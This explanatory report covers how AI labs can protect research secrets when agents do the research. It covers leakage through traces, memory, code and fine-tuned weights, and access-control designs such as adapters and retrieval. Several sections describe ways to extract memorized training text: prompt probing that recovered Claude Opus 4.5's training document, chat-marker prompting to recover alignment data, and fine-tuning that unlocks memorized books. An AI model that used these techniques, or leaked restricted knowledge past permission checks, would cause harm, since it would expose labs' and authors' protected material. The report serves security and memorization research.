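# Protecting research secrets when AI systems do the research

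## What a research secret is and where it is kept when AI does the work

Companies that develop AI publish some of what they learn and keep the rest to themselves. A research secret is an unpublished technique, result or piece of know-how that makes AI systems materially better or cheaper. It might be a way to design a model, choose and clean the text it is trained on, correct its behavior afterwards, or run it cheaply. Until recently, such secrets were kept in researchers' memories and in the messages, documents and code they wrote. AI systems now do a growing part of the research, so the secrets are also in the records of that work and in models later trained on those records.

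The fullest account of how to protect these secrets is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States. It defines "algorithmic insights" as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation. It excludes the computing power and raw data that go into a model, the finished model, and general knowledge already public, unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

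### Models, training and three kinds of secret

A language model, the kind of AI behind chat assistants and coding tools, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two of the simple processing units in the model's network. Developers train the model by showing it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model gets one wrong. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field. Post-training then adapts the model for use. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and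 penalise bad ones. When someone asks the trained model a question, it computes an answer from the weights without changing them, a step called inference.

RAND sorts research secrets by these stages. A training secret might be a rule for dividing a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text. A post-training secret might be a way to turn people's preferences between two answers into a reward for the model. An inference secret might be a way to produce answers faster by having a small, fast model draft the next few words and a large one check them. All three methods have now been published, but a lab that found one early and kept it private would have held a research secret.

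What such a secret is worth is harder to say. Better techniques, published and unpublished together, halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, by the estimate RAND cites. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the private share from the public one. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

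ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β₁ log(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score and c is the amount of computing used to train it. The term δ depends only on the release period, so it measures progress shared across the field. The term ν depends only on the developer, so it measures what one company does consistently better than others with the same computing. The remainder, ε, is specific to the individual model. For the best models of their day, computing accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Among smaller models the developer mattered a great deal, and some companies got up to 61 times as much out of the same computing as others.

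The developer term is only a rough stand-in for secrets. It also includes the quality of a company's data, which RAND's definition excludes, and it misses any technique that a company used for one model but not the next. That omission could be large, since models from the same developer differed 41-fold in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Even so, the result suggests that a stolen technique would let a poorly equipped lab reach a given level below the frontier with much less hardware, but would not by itself bring that lab to the frontier.

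### What makes a secret hard to keep

RAND names four properties that determine how hard a secret is to protect. The first is size. A new way of wording instructions to a model fits into a sentence or two, while a custom training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorize. The second is access, meaning how many people need the secret to do their jobs. The third is the medium, which determines how the secret can be stolen, since a thief can copy a file but has to persuade or trick a person into revealing what they know. The fourth is observability, or how much an outsider can work out from the product. Competitors could easily notice and imitate the idea of a model that reasons at length before it answers, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

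A secret's value to a thief also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily a technique carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is the time until a better method replaces the technique or somebody else discovers it independently, which may be weeks or years.

RAND saw no strong connection between a secret's value and the amount of data it takes up. Participants in its expert workshop thought that an idea as compact as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying most current language models, could escape through an overheard phone call. This is expert judgement rather than a count of actual thefts, but arithmetic supports it. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, and a lab can keep a file of that size on a few guarded servers and watch for large transfers. A paragraph on how to train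 the model fills about a kilobyte, two billion times less, and as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to convey it. So little text is enough because the listener already knows nearly everything else from the published literature on building language models.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run that model immediately. Stealing a technique doesn't provide a model, but the thief can apply the technique to every model they later train, if they have the chips, data and engineers.

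A short description leaves out tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not written down, such as which experiments tend to fail and why. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) mention in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that researchers who watch over a large training run rely on rules of thumb and step in as problems arise. Published spending figures rarely include the cost of gaining such experience. When the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of one of its models, the sum excluded all the earlier research and trial experiments. A rival who learned only the final settings would lack what those experiments had taught. In a lab staffed by people, this gap gives only partial protection because people change jobs, and RAND notes that a former employee may not realise that what they remember is a company secret.

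### Agents and their traces

An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as one that makes plans, adapts and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. A language model on its own only produces text. When it writes a request in an agreed format, such as to open a file or run a program, the software around it carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text. Each such request is a tool call. The prompt is all the text the model receives as input, including instructions and attached documents.

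AI systems can take over parts of every stage of AI research, which Chan and colleagues divide into finding ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents a research question and full access to a Linux machine in Amazon's cloud, where they could pass work to subagents and keep a running research log. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) is closer to the secrets at issue here, because its agents looked for new algorithms for training language models by reinforcement learning. AI proposed the ideas, helped to implement them and reflected on the outcome.

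An AI agent doing research leaves a trace, which is a stored record of its prompts, replies, reasoning, tool calls and file activity. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a documentation page for developers, describes a dashboard that shows the recorded inputs, outputs and duration of each step. Recording is on by default, and developers can export the traces. Chan and colleagues observe that logs and written reasoning make an AI system's work easier to audit than the same work by a person. But if a record is detailed enough for an auditor to reconstruct the research, a thief who obtains it can do the same.

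### One recipe in two labs

In an invented example, a lab switches its training text from mostly web pages to mostly mathematics and code 60 per cent of the way through pre-training, and at the same moment halves the size of the adjustments to the weights. Together, the two changes let the lab reach its target score with a third less computing, but either change alone ruins the run.

In the human lab, six researchers found the training recipe over a winter. They remember the recipe and the runs that collapsed. The recipe is also in the team's chat, in the notebooks where they mixed code with charts and comments, and in the program that launches the training. Keeping it in these places is already a security problem. RAND describes an invented company where someone pastes a whole training recipe into a Slack channel open to dozens of employees, a colleague downloads it to a laptop, and afterwards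 nobody can establish how many copies exist. But most of the human lab's files contain little detail, and the code contains the settings without the reasons for them. Those reasons are in the six researchers' memories, which an intruder can't copy and their employer can't erase.

In the agent lab, two researchers suspected that the timing of the training text mattered, and they had agents run four hundred small experiments on it in two weeks. Fewer people know the recipe than in the human lab, but it is also in five places that the human lab lacks or has only in a much poorer form.

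The prompts came first, and anyone who reads a request to find the best moment for switching to mathematics learns which question the lab thinks worth asking. The two researchers and every subagent that receives a copy can read it, and if the agents run on another company's model, the text also passes through that company's computers. Agents may also send material outside the lab as a routine part of a task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the experimenters told the agent to use three outside AI reviewing tools, and a lab that did the same with a secret result would show its draft to three more organisations. The lab can delete its own copy of a prompt at any time, but how long the other copies last depends on contracts and on the practices of the companies that hold them.

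The traces contain more, including all four hundred experiments, failures among them, and whatever the agents wrote about why each one failed. Much of what was tacit knowledge in the human lab is here written down in a searchable file. The engineers who debug the agents can open it, and sometimes an outside firm can too. For example, the agent-monitoring software of Sentry, a logging company, records prompts, messages, responses, and tool inputs and outputs by default. A lab can delete its traces on a schedule, but it has reasons to keep them, since they are evidence of what the agents did and useful material for training the next model. Deleting them also does not remove copies that someone has already exported.

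Searching the traces for the recipe and cutting it out does not help much either. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with research shared by several institutions, warns that an attacker can infer a secret from messages that look harmless individually. Three messages would be enough to reveal the invented recipe if one gave a mixture of texts, another a point in the run, and the third a halved setting. The paper also cautions that measured leakage rates vary by field, so its figures should not be applied to an AI lab, but the mechanism does not depend on anything specific to a field.

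Agent memory is a store of notes that an agent writes for later use and that the software loads into future prompts. A useful agent would keep a note such as "Switch at sixty per cent and halve the step, or the run fails." Anyone who starts a task with the same memory may then receive this training recipe, even if the task has nothing to do with training. The note does not expire on its own. It is easy to delete if someone remembers that it exists, but by then agents may have copied it into other notes.

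The secret is also in the code. The agents in the agent lab wrote far more code than the human lab had, with comments that explain the switch. Everyone with access to the code store can read those comments, and the lab's coding assistants may be able to as well. RAND warns that an assistant with broad access can reproduce a restricted technique in its suggestions to an employee who isn't allowed to open the original file. Version-control software normally keeps earlier versions, so a programmer who deletes a passage from the current file leaves it in the history and in every colleague's copy. Removing it entirely is possible but laborious.

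The last place is the weights of another model. Suppose the agent lab trains its next internal model on the year's prompts, traces, notes and code, so that it learns how the lab works. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats prompts and the databases a model consults as outside the model, which stays the same when they are removed. Fine-tuning, however, changes the weights, which are the model. If the recipe has entered the weights, anyone allowed to query the model can try to extract it, including employees who could never open the training team's files and, if the lab releases the model, the general public. The recipe lasts as long as any copy of the weights, and perhaps longer, because labs also train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones.

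A secret is hardest to delete from a model's weights. They contain no line of text to remove, and erasing the original documents does nothing to a model that has already learned from them. The dependable remedy is to return to an older copy of the weights and train again without the material. This is easier if the lab used a fine-tuning method that puts what is new into an adapter, a separate set of weights attached to an unchanged base model, because discarding the adapter restores the old model. At the second of its five levels of protection, RAND advises reviewing such training beforehand and keeping the resulting model within the same security boundary as the secret, meaning the line around the people, machines and models that may handle it. A model does not retain every sentence of its training text in recoverable form, so a recipe that appeared once may leave nothing a questioner could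 use. A recipe that recurs through four hundred traces is more likely to survive.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how closely real companies resemble the agent lab. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of how developers build and use their most advanced systems as limited, especially for systems used only inside companies. The evidence therefore has to come from published systems, accidents, experiments, security plans and disputes over disclosure. For each, the questions are what leaks, to whom, what limits the leak, and how that limit hinders the researchers and the outsiders who want to check their work.

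## Google's coding models trained on its own code

Google has trained language models on its private engineering records for several years and has published a detailed account of one of them. Business Insider's *Google quietly launches internal AI model named 'Goose' to help employees write* described an early example, an employee-only model called Goose, in February 2024. According to internal documents, Goose was a descendant of Gemini, Google's main family of language models, and its training drew on 25 years of engineering at the company. It could answer questions about Google's own technologies and write code with its internal tools. Much of that engineering experience is recorded in logs. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* lists, among other things, individual edits to code, build results (a build turns source code into a running program), the edits that repaired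 failed builds, and the changes that answered reviewers' comments.

In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that Google had formed a team to catch up with Anthropic in coding and was relying more on models trained on its internal code. Google reportedly cannot release these models, and retellings of the article differ on why. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* attributes this to how little Google's code resembles the public code that coding models usually learn from. heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* attributes it to the trade secrets in the models. A competitor could gain a great deal by questioning a model that holds trade secrets, but an outsider would gain little from one whose training code is merely unusual. Both reasons may be true, and both accounts depend on one article with unnamed sources.

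### What went into Gemini for Google

*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini for Google, a version of Gemini adapted to the company's own software. It is unclear whether this is one of the models in the April report. The training set of about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) included design documents, internal questions and answers, bug reports, performance logs, and code from a repository of billions of lines.

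Much of it records how engineers work. Google's code editor saves a series of snapshots as someone types. If the build fails at the second snapshot and succeeds at the fifth, the difference between them is an example of how to fix that error. The team collected millions of these examples without asking anyone to label them. Other records show which tools an engineer used, what they searched for and which documents they opened. These records capture engineers' tacit knowledge. Kini and colleagues describe only records of human work, but an AI lab could process its research agents' traces in the same way.

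For editing tasks, the model received the original code and an instruction, and learned to predict the change. In symbols, training raised the probability

P(Δ | code, instruction)

where Δ is the edit that the engineer actually made. The team first tried this kind of training on a Gemini model that had already finished pre-training. The model became good at Google's internal tasks and much worse at others. On competitive programming problems its score fell from 16.6 to 1.3 per cent. The team then started from an earlier saved copy of Gemini, before the last phase of pre-training, and mixed some of the original training data back in. That brought the score up to 12.0 per cent, still more than a quarter below the original. Finally, post-training used selected examples from Google's tools, including anonymised logs of what employees had asked and whether they accepted the answer. Anonymising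 a log protects the employee, but it leaves any technique described there intact.

In September 2025 Google compared Gemini for Google with ordinary Gemini among 29,000 developers, who did not know which model they had. Over seven working days, those with Gemini for Google needed 23 per cent fewer rounds of conversation to get what they wanted. They accepted about 4.5 per cent more of the suggested code, and accepted code was 16.8 per cent more likely to remain in the final submission. The test may overstate the gain somewhat. Users of ordinary Gemini complained that quality had dropped, and some looked for ways around the experiment to get Gemini for Google back. They had evidently used it before, and habits formed with one model could make another seem worse. Ordinary Gemini was also represented by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models had already surpassed when the paper appeared. But the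 sample was large and the assignment blind, so these problems are unlikely to account for the whole improvement.

Kini and colleagues say that the datasets, code and infrastructure are confidential and that Google cannot make them public. They also withhold the exact mixture of training data, giving only an illustrative breakdown. The team found the real proportions by testing many mixtures on smaller models, and those proportions are a research secret in RAND's sense. The paper does disclose some failures, including a dataset meant to improve reasoning that made the model worse at calling tools. It does not discuss file permissions, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google left restricted files out of the trillion tokens or limited who may query the model.

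### How training removes file permissions

A file server keeps a list of who may open each file and checks it whenever someone requests that file. To train a model, a company first copies text from many files into a common pool, using a program whose own account has permission to read all of them. The access lists are not part of the text, so the program does not copy them into the pool.

The training algorithm then takes a batch of n examples and works out how each would change the weights. It averages these changes and applies the result:

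w′ = w − η (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here w stands for the weights before the step and w′ for the weights after it. Each g is the gradient from one example, the direction of weight change that would increase the error on that example, and η sets how far the weights move the opposite way. Once the algorithm has added the gradients together, nothing in w′ identifies which part of the change came from which file. The model later computes its answers from the prompt and the weights, so the questioner's identity enters the calculation only if the company puts it into the prompt.

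Suppose a lab has a training team and a data team of ten people each, and two people belong to both. The training team's folder contains the invented agent lab's recipe, which switches text at 60 per cent and halves the step. In a similar scenario from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a researcher on the data team needs to know how a secret recipe's efficiency depends on the training text. The head of the training team sends her a summary that answers the question but omits the recipe.

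Now the lab trains one model on both folders and gives all eighteen people access to it. The same researcher asks it to draft settings for a small trial run. The model suggests a switch at 60 per cent and a smaller step, because successful runs in its training data looked like that. She has not tried to get around any rule and may not realise that she has read a secret. The file server still blocks her from opening the recipe, and its log shows no access. The training team can learn the data team's secrets in the same way.

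The model may not have retained the recipe well enough to reproduce it, although researchers have recovered training text from other models. Before the training, the lab could check the access list to see who could read the recipe. Now it no longer knows who can obtain it, because that depends on what the weights contain and what someone thinks to ask the model.

Military planners face the same problem with classified files. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relays a warning from Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that a model shared across the department could reveal secrets to staff without the right clearance. This concerned him more than secrets reaching the public. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, German (2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, on what happens when every analyst's assistant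 has learned all of an agency's secrets: "Compartmentalization goes out the window." Raymond's company sells software for avoiding this, but his argument follows from how training works.

One possible fix is to tell the model who is asking and instruct it to refuse when that person lacks permission. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) warns that models can appear to respect such limits and then fail on real data or detailed policies. The file server applies its rule every time, but a model must infer from a question's wording whether the rule applies. In the example, the model would have to recognise that a request for trial settings is also a request for the recipe.

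### Restricting the files or the users

Microsoft researchers propose a stricter rule in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025): a model may learn only from content that all of its users are allowed to see. If U is the set of users and A₁ to Aₖ are the sets of people who may open each of the k training files, the rule is

U ⊆ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ

In the two-team lab, only the two people who belong to both teams could use the combined model. Adding another folder can shrink that group but never enlarge it, so a model trained on everything in a large company might have no permitted users. Microsoft applies the rule in Copilot Tuning, which companies use to adapt a model to their own documents. Microsoft says the tuned model keeps the access lists of its training files, and that the system compares them with the list of people who may use the model. The customer must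 retrain the model when the underlying files change, according to itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which reproduces a Microsoft notice.

A lab that wants many people to use its model has to leave restricted files out of the training data. This is the simplest remedy and the only one that keeps the secret out of every copy of the weights, but the lab must first find everywhere the secret appears. The recipe's folder is easy to exclude, but a reviewer's comment that mentions the halved step, or an engineer's record of repairing a failed run, may be among millions of ordinary entries. Exclusion also makes the model less useful, especially for research, where the restricted files tend to contain the best methods. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German, "You don't feed it enough and then it can't do its job."

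RAND's rule that such a model must stay within the secret's security boundary leaves more room for judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not forbid the training, but they advise against indiscriminate use of highly sensitive secrets in models whose outputs outsiders can see, and they would limit what the outputs reveal. Google's reported decision not to release its internal models fits this advice. It is harder to decide where the boundary runs inside the company. At RAND's second level, where the rule appears, managers restrict sensitive research informally, and a lab might treat its whole staff as being inside one boundary. At the third level, each compartment has its own list of authorised people, so a model shared by the training and data teams would cross a boundary even if it never left the company. RAND's researcher would still receive her summary through a logged and monitored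 channel, but she could bypass that channel by asking the model the same question.

### Separate weights for each compartment

A lab could train a full model for each team, but that multiplies the cost of training. With ten compartments there are 1,023 possible combinations of one or more, and employees may be entitled to many different ones. Adapters are much cheaper. The most common type, LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), leaves a table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables:

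W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has sixteen columns and A has sixteen rows, together they contain about 131,000 weights, or 1/128 as many. The lab trains one such pair on each team's files and loads it only for people on that team's list. Ordinary software can check the list before the model runs, and users cannot extract knowledge from weights that are not loaded.

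Researchers have proposed several ways to choose the adapter. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) gives each level of access its own adapter and its own key, which is a special token. A small network recognises the key and activates a single adapter, so one user might get a full answer and another a version with the sensitive parts masked. This network is itself trained, so the lab has to trust that it learned to recognise keys correctly. *PermDoRA* (2026) deals with people who belong to several teams. It stores one adapter for each subject and, when someone asks a question, merges the adapters that person may use. Ten compartments therefore need ten adapters on top of a shared one, and answering takes no more computation when more adapters are merged. The paper also studies how merged adapters interfere with one another.

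There is still little evidence on how well such systems keep secrets apart. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called access advantage. They calculate it once using membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a particular text was in the training data, and once by comparing how useful the model's answers are. They report that their adapter-based methods worked on five public datasets, which include graduate-level science questions and biomedical research. Those subjects are probably easier to separate than the files of two teams working on the same model, who share a vocabulary and often discuss the same experiments.

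Adapters also have practical drawbacks. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) argues that distributing them securely becomes impractical as models grow and levels of access multiply, and that combining them for each question complicates the systems that run the model. Kini and colleagues rejected LoRA for training Gemini for Google because they judged it too small to absorb a trillion tokens. That objection is weaker for one research team's folder, which is far smaller. But a lab that divides its training data also loses what a model could have learned by comparing the folders, such as how the recipe behaves with a new mixture of text.

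### Unlearning and retrieval

If the recipe is already in a shared model, the lab can try unlearning, which means changing the weights so that the model loses particular knowledge and keeps the rest. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes knowledge in a model as so entangled and widely distributed that separating restricted knowledge from general ability is nearly impossible without damaging the model. The paper uses this point to support a method that leaves the weights unchanged, and it does not test unlearning. Changing the weights can, however, affect abilities well outside the intended area. In Google's first attempt at Gemini for Google, training on internal code nearly wiped out the model's ability to solve competitive programming problems.

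Checking whether unlearning worked is even harder. If the lab asks the unlearned model for the recipe and gets a wrong answer, it learns only that this question failed. A differently worded question might still reveal the recipe, as might a request for code in which the recipe is implicit. Unlearning may make a leak less likely, but a lab would need stronger evidence than a set of failed questions before giving the data team a model that had learned the training team's recipe.

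Retrieval avoids the problem by keeping the secret out of the weights. The company stores its documents in a searchable library. When someone asks a question, the software searches the documents that person may open and adds relevant passages to the prompt, and the model answers from them. German illustrates this with an intelligence analyst who works on Iraq. Her library has no classified reports on China, and neither did the model's training data, so the assistant cannot answer a question about them. If she changes jobs, an administrator edits her permissions, and nobody has to retrain the model.

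The retrieved passages do enter the prompt, and from there the answer and the trace. Some of the government systems German describes delete questions and answers when a session ends, but a lab that wants a record of its agents' work would have to keep those copies and protect them. In a shared conversation, a passage that only one participant is allowed to read can also appear in an answer that everyone sees. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* demonstrates attacks on both retrieval and fine-tuned models, so it applies its rule to both. If agents open files by themselves, the lab also has to decide whose permissions they use.

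The best argument for training despite these risks is that some of a company's knowledge is not in any document. From thousands of repairs, a model can learn to check a certain setting first when a build fails, while a search would find only the written rules for build files. Kini and colleagues call the results of retrieval "quite mixed", though they did not compare it with their own method. Their experiment offers indirect evidence that training helps. Both groups of developers used a coding agent that could plan, edit several files and correct itself after failed tests, yet ordinary Gemini needed significantly more attempts to get Google's internal build rules right.

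The gains can be large at Google's scale. In one project, engineers used the adapted model to convert identification numbers in the advertising software to a longer format, in an estimated half the time it would have taken by hand. Another system uses the model to find and rewrite inefficient code, which saves an estimated 500,000 processor cores per quarter. If most engineers could already read most of the training files, Google gave up little secrecy by training on them. An AI lab that trained a model on its research records would give up more, because those records hold the tacit knowledge that competitors most lack.

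## The training document recovered from Claude Opus 4.5

At least once, a released model has reproduced a long internal company text almost word for word. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. Richard Weiss, who likes to probe new models, asked it for its system message, the instructions a company places before every conversation. Claude models often invent parts of this message. The output included a section called "soul_overview", and Weiss asked for all of it. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*, he had several copies of Claude reconstruct the text together. The text was about 14,000 tokens long and described the character, ethics and priorities that Anthropic wanted Claude to have.

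Weiss at first suspected another hallucination. In his post on the forum LessWrong, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, he reports that he regenerated one response ten times and the only change was a dropped parenthetical. Other users got identical snippets, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'*.

Such repeats suggest that the text was not invented, because a model normally picks each token at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far. Even if every token in a 1,000-token passage had a 99 per cent chance of repeating, the whole passage would repeat only about once in 23,000 attempts. But repeats are not proof, because software can be set to take the most probable token every time, and then an invented passage would repeat too. Better evidence was that Claude Opus 4, released that May,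 could not reproduce the text.

On 2 December, Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns to imitate example texts. Without giving an error rate, she wrote that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate but that "most are pretty faithful to the underlying document".

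Anthropic published the full document, now called a constitution, on 21 January 2026. It is over 35,000 tokens long (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Two Anthropic employees shared the announcement in a LessWrong post, also titled *Claude's new constitution*, and said the document contains almost everything in the recovered text. Outsiders still can't work out how accurate the recovery was, because Askell was revising the document in the meantime and any difference between the two texts could be either the model's error or her edit.

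Anthropic lost little, since it already planned to publish the document. But the recovered text let competitors read about a training method seven weeks early. Anthropic explained its reasoning to the model at length instead of giving it a list of rules, an approach The Decoder called unique in the industry.

### Why a model memorizes some texts

Memorization is the storing of training text in a model's weights in a form that someone can later reproduce, exactly or nearly. Extraction means recovering such text by questioning the model. Both come down to probability. If p is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of a passage, the model produces the passage with probability

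P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Training raises these factors for the texts it uses. If a passage appears only once among a trillion tokens, the increase is small and later training may undo it. Each repetition raises the factors again. Anthropic's document was repeated in this way. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude also writes new training material from it, such as conversations where the constitution is relevant and rankings of possible replies. That describes the published version, but Anthropic probably used the earlier draft in a similar way.

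Distinctive wording makes a stored text easier to retrieve. A common phrase has thousands of different continuations in the training data, so the model spreads its probability among them, while a heading that occurs in only one document has a single continuation. But unpredictable text is harder to learn. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models reproduced such text with more errors. Unusual wording therefore helps extraction mainly when the text has appeared often enough for the model to learn it.

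Researchers usually test for memorization by giving a model 50 tokens of a training text and checking whether it produces the next 50. Most have counted only exact matches (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026). Weiss's dropped parenthetical would fail that test, although a reader would lose almost nothing. A near-exact test allows a few insertions, deletions or substitutions. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used both tests to measure how much of *The Da Vinci Code* they could extract from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, they could expect to recover 12.3 per cent of the novel exactly and 18.7 per cent with at most five tokens changed per passage.

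A match proves nothing if the model could have guessed the text. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare training texts with similar texts that the model never saw. They gave another open model, OLMo 2 32B, the openings of Wikipedia passages from before and after its training data ended. The model produced the next ten tokens for 7.54 per cent of the older passages, compared with 1.84 per cent expected from guessing alone. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent. Long matches are thus much better evidence than short ones. The results also show that the model could reproduce only a small part of its training text.

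### Recovering a training set by its meaning

Weiss had a title to ask for, whereas Barbero and colleagues wanted to recover a large training set without knowing anything in it. They sought what they call alignment data, the questions, answers and exercises that developers select to improve a model's skills, such as mathematics or following instructions. This material is expensive to collect, and companies regard it as a competitive asset.

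To check their results, the team chose two models whose developers had published the training data. OLMo 2 was fine-tuned on 939,000 examples, and Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In a chat model's training data, special markers show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Developers add these markers only in post-training, so the model associates them with post-training data. When the team gave OLMo 2 only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model generated a question and then an answer. The team collected a million such outputs from the 13-billion-weight version.

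They compared each output with the real training examples by meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If u and v are two such lists, each scaled to length one, their similarity is

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

A score of 1 means the lists are identical, and the team counted anything above 0.95 as memorized. One output was a question about how much a man had borrowed if he paid 5,400 rupees in interest over three years at 12 per cent. The matching training example contained almost the same question, plus a list of possible answers and some reasoning. The two scored 0.97 for similarity of meaning, but only 0.43 on a test that counts differing characters. Almost none of the outputs would have counted as memorized under the usual cut-off of 0.9 for such string tests. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string tests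 miss at least nine tenths of what a user can extract.

For each real training example, the researchers looked for the closest match among the million outputs. Some matches were much closer than others, and the researchers do not give a single percentage for how much of the training set they recovered. The closest matches tended to be for examples that resembled material from earlier training or that occurred in several versions.

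Scoring by meaning can count two texts as a match even when their details differ. One pair that passed the cut-off had a problem about a girl 54 inches tall with a brother and another about a girl 55 inches tall with a sister. The change hardly affects a school exercise, but the numbers in a training recipe are the secret. The study also lacks the comparison with similar, unseen questions that Cooper and colleagues call for, so some matches may show only that school mathematics problems are much alike.

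The team then tested whether the recovered data was useful. They filtered the outputs with Google's Gemini 2.5 and used about 930,000 of them to fine-tune a smaller OLMo 2 model that had not yet been post-trained. It averaged 49.7 per cent on eight standard tests, against 50.9 per cent for the same model fine-tuned on the original data. It was better at school mathematics (78.5 against 73.8 per cent) but much worse at following precise instructions (50.3 against 66.2 per cent). A competitor could therefore have gained most of the dataset's benefit without seeing it. Memorization may not fully explain this result, because a model also improves when it learns from new answers by a more capable model (distillation).

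More surprisingly, Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced some of its reinforcement learning problems word for word, even though reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to write the questions. The team also trained a Qwen2.5 model on 57,000 problems, collected outputs from it, and trained a fresh copy on 57,000 of those outputs. The copy performed about as well as the first model on four mathematics tests.

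Barbero and colleagues suggest how a model might learn a question when developers train it only on the answer. If Q is the question, A the answer, w the weights before a training step and w′ the weights after it, then approximately

log P(Q; w′) ≈ log P(Q; w) + η ∇log P(A | Q; w) · ∇log P(Q; w)

Here η is the size of the step, and each ∇ term is the direction of weight change that most increases the probability written after it. If the two directions partly align, their dot product is positive, and training on the answer also makes the question more probable. The team presents this as speculation. If it is right, a model that a lab trained only on its agents' replies could still store the researchers' prompts.

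The method doesn't work directly on most commercial services, because the company's software inserts the markers and users can't leave the rest of the turn blank. That wouldn't stop an engineer inside a lab who can run an internal model directly.

### Harmless fine-tuning and hidden text

Companies train chat models to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested whether this training removes the passages from the model or only makes them harder to obtain. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, a task a company might give a writing assistant. They gave the models summaries of excerpts from books left out of the fine-tuning and collected 100 answers for each excerpt.

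Their main measure is the share of a book's words that fall in a matching run of at least five words, after removing phrases already in the summary. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged about 7 per cent, with no run longer than 26 words. Afterwards the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text by more than thirty other authors. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well on the one book tested, while machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the books were already in the weights and that fine-tuning on familiar text made them accessible again.

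Cooper and colleagues list this study among those that rely on matches too short to separate memorization from guessing. Liu and colleagues ran two controls with unrelated books, and chance matches were well below their results. The criticism still affects the headline figure, because 77 per cent of the matching words were in runs of only five to nine words when the models had learned from Murakami and answered on other authors. But guessing cannot explain the longest matches. GPT-4o reproduced 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

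Llama 3.1 405B gives the clearest evidence, because Meta released versions from before and after post-training. The earlier version reached 92 per cent on the five-word measure. Post-training reduced this to between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. A lab that tests an internal model only by asking it for a secret could therefore find that the model does not reveal it, then lose that protection when another team fine-tunes the model for an unrelated task.

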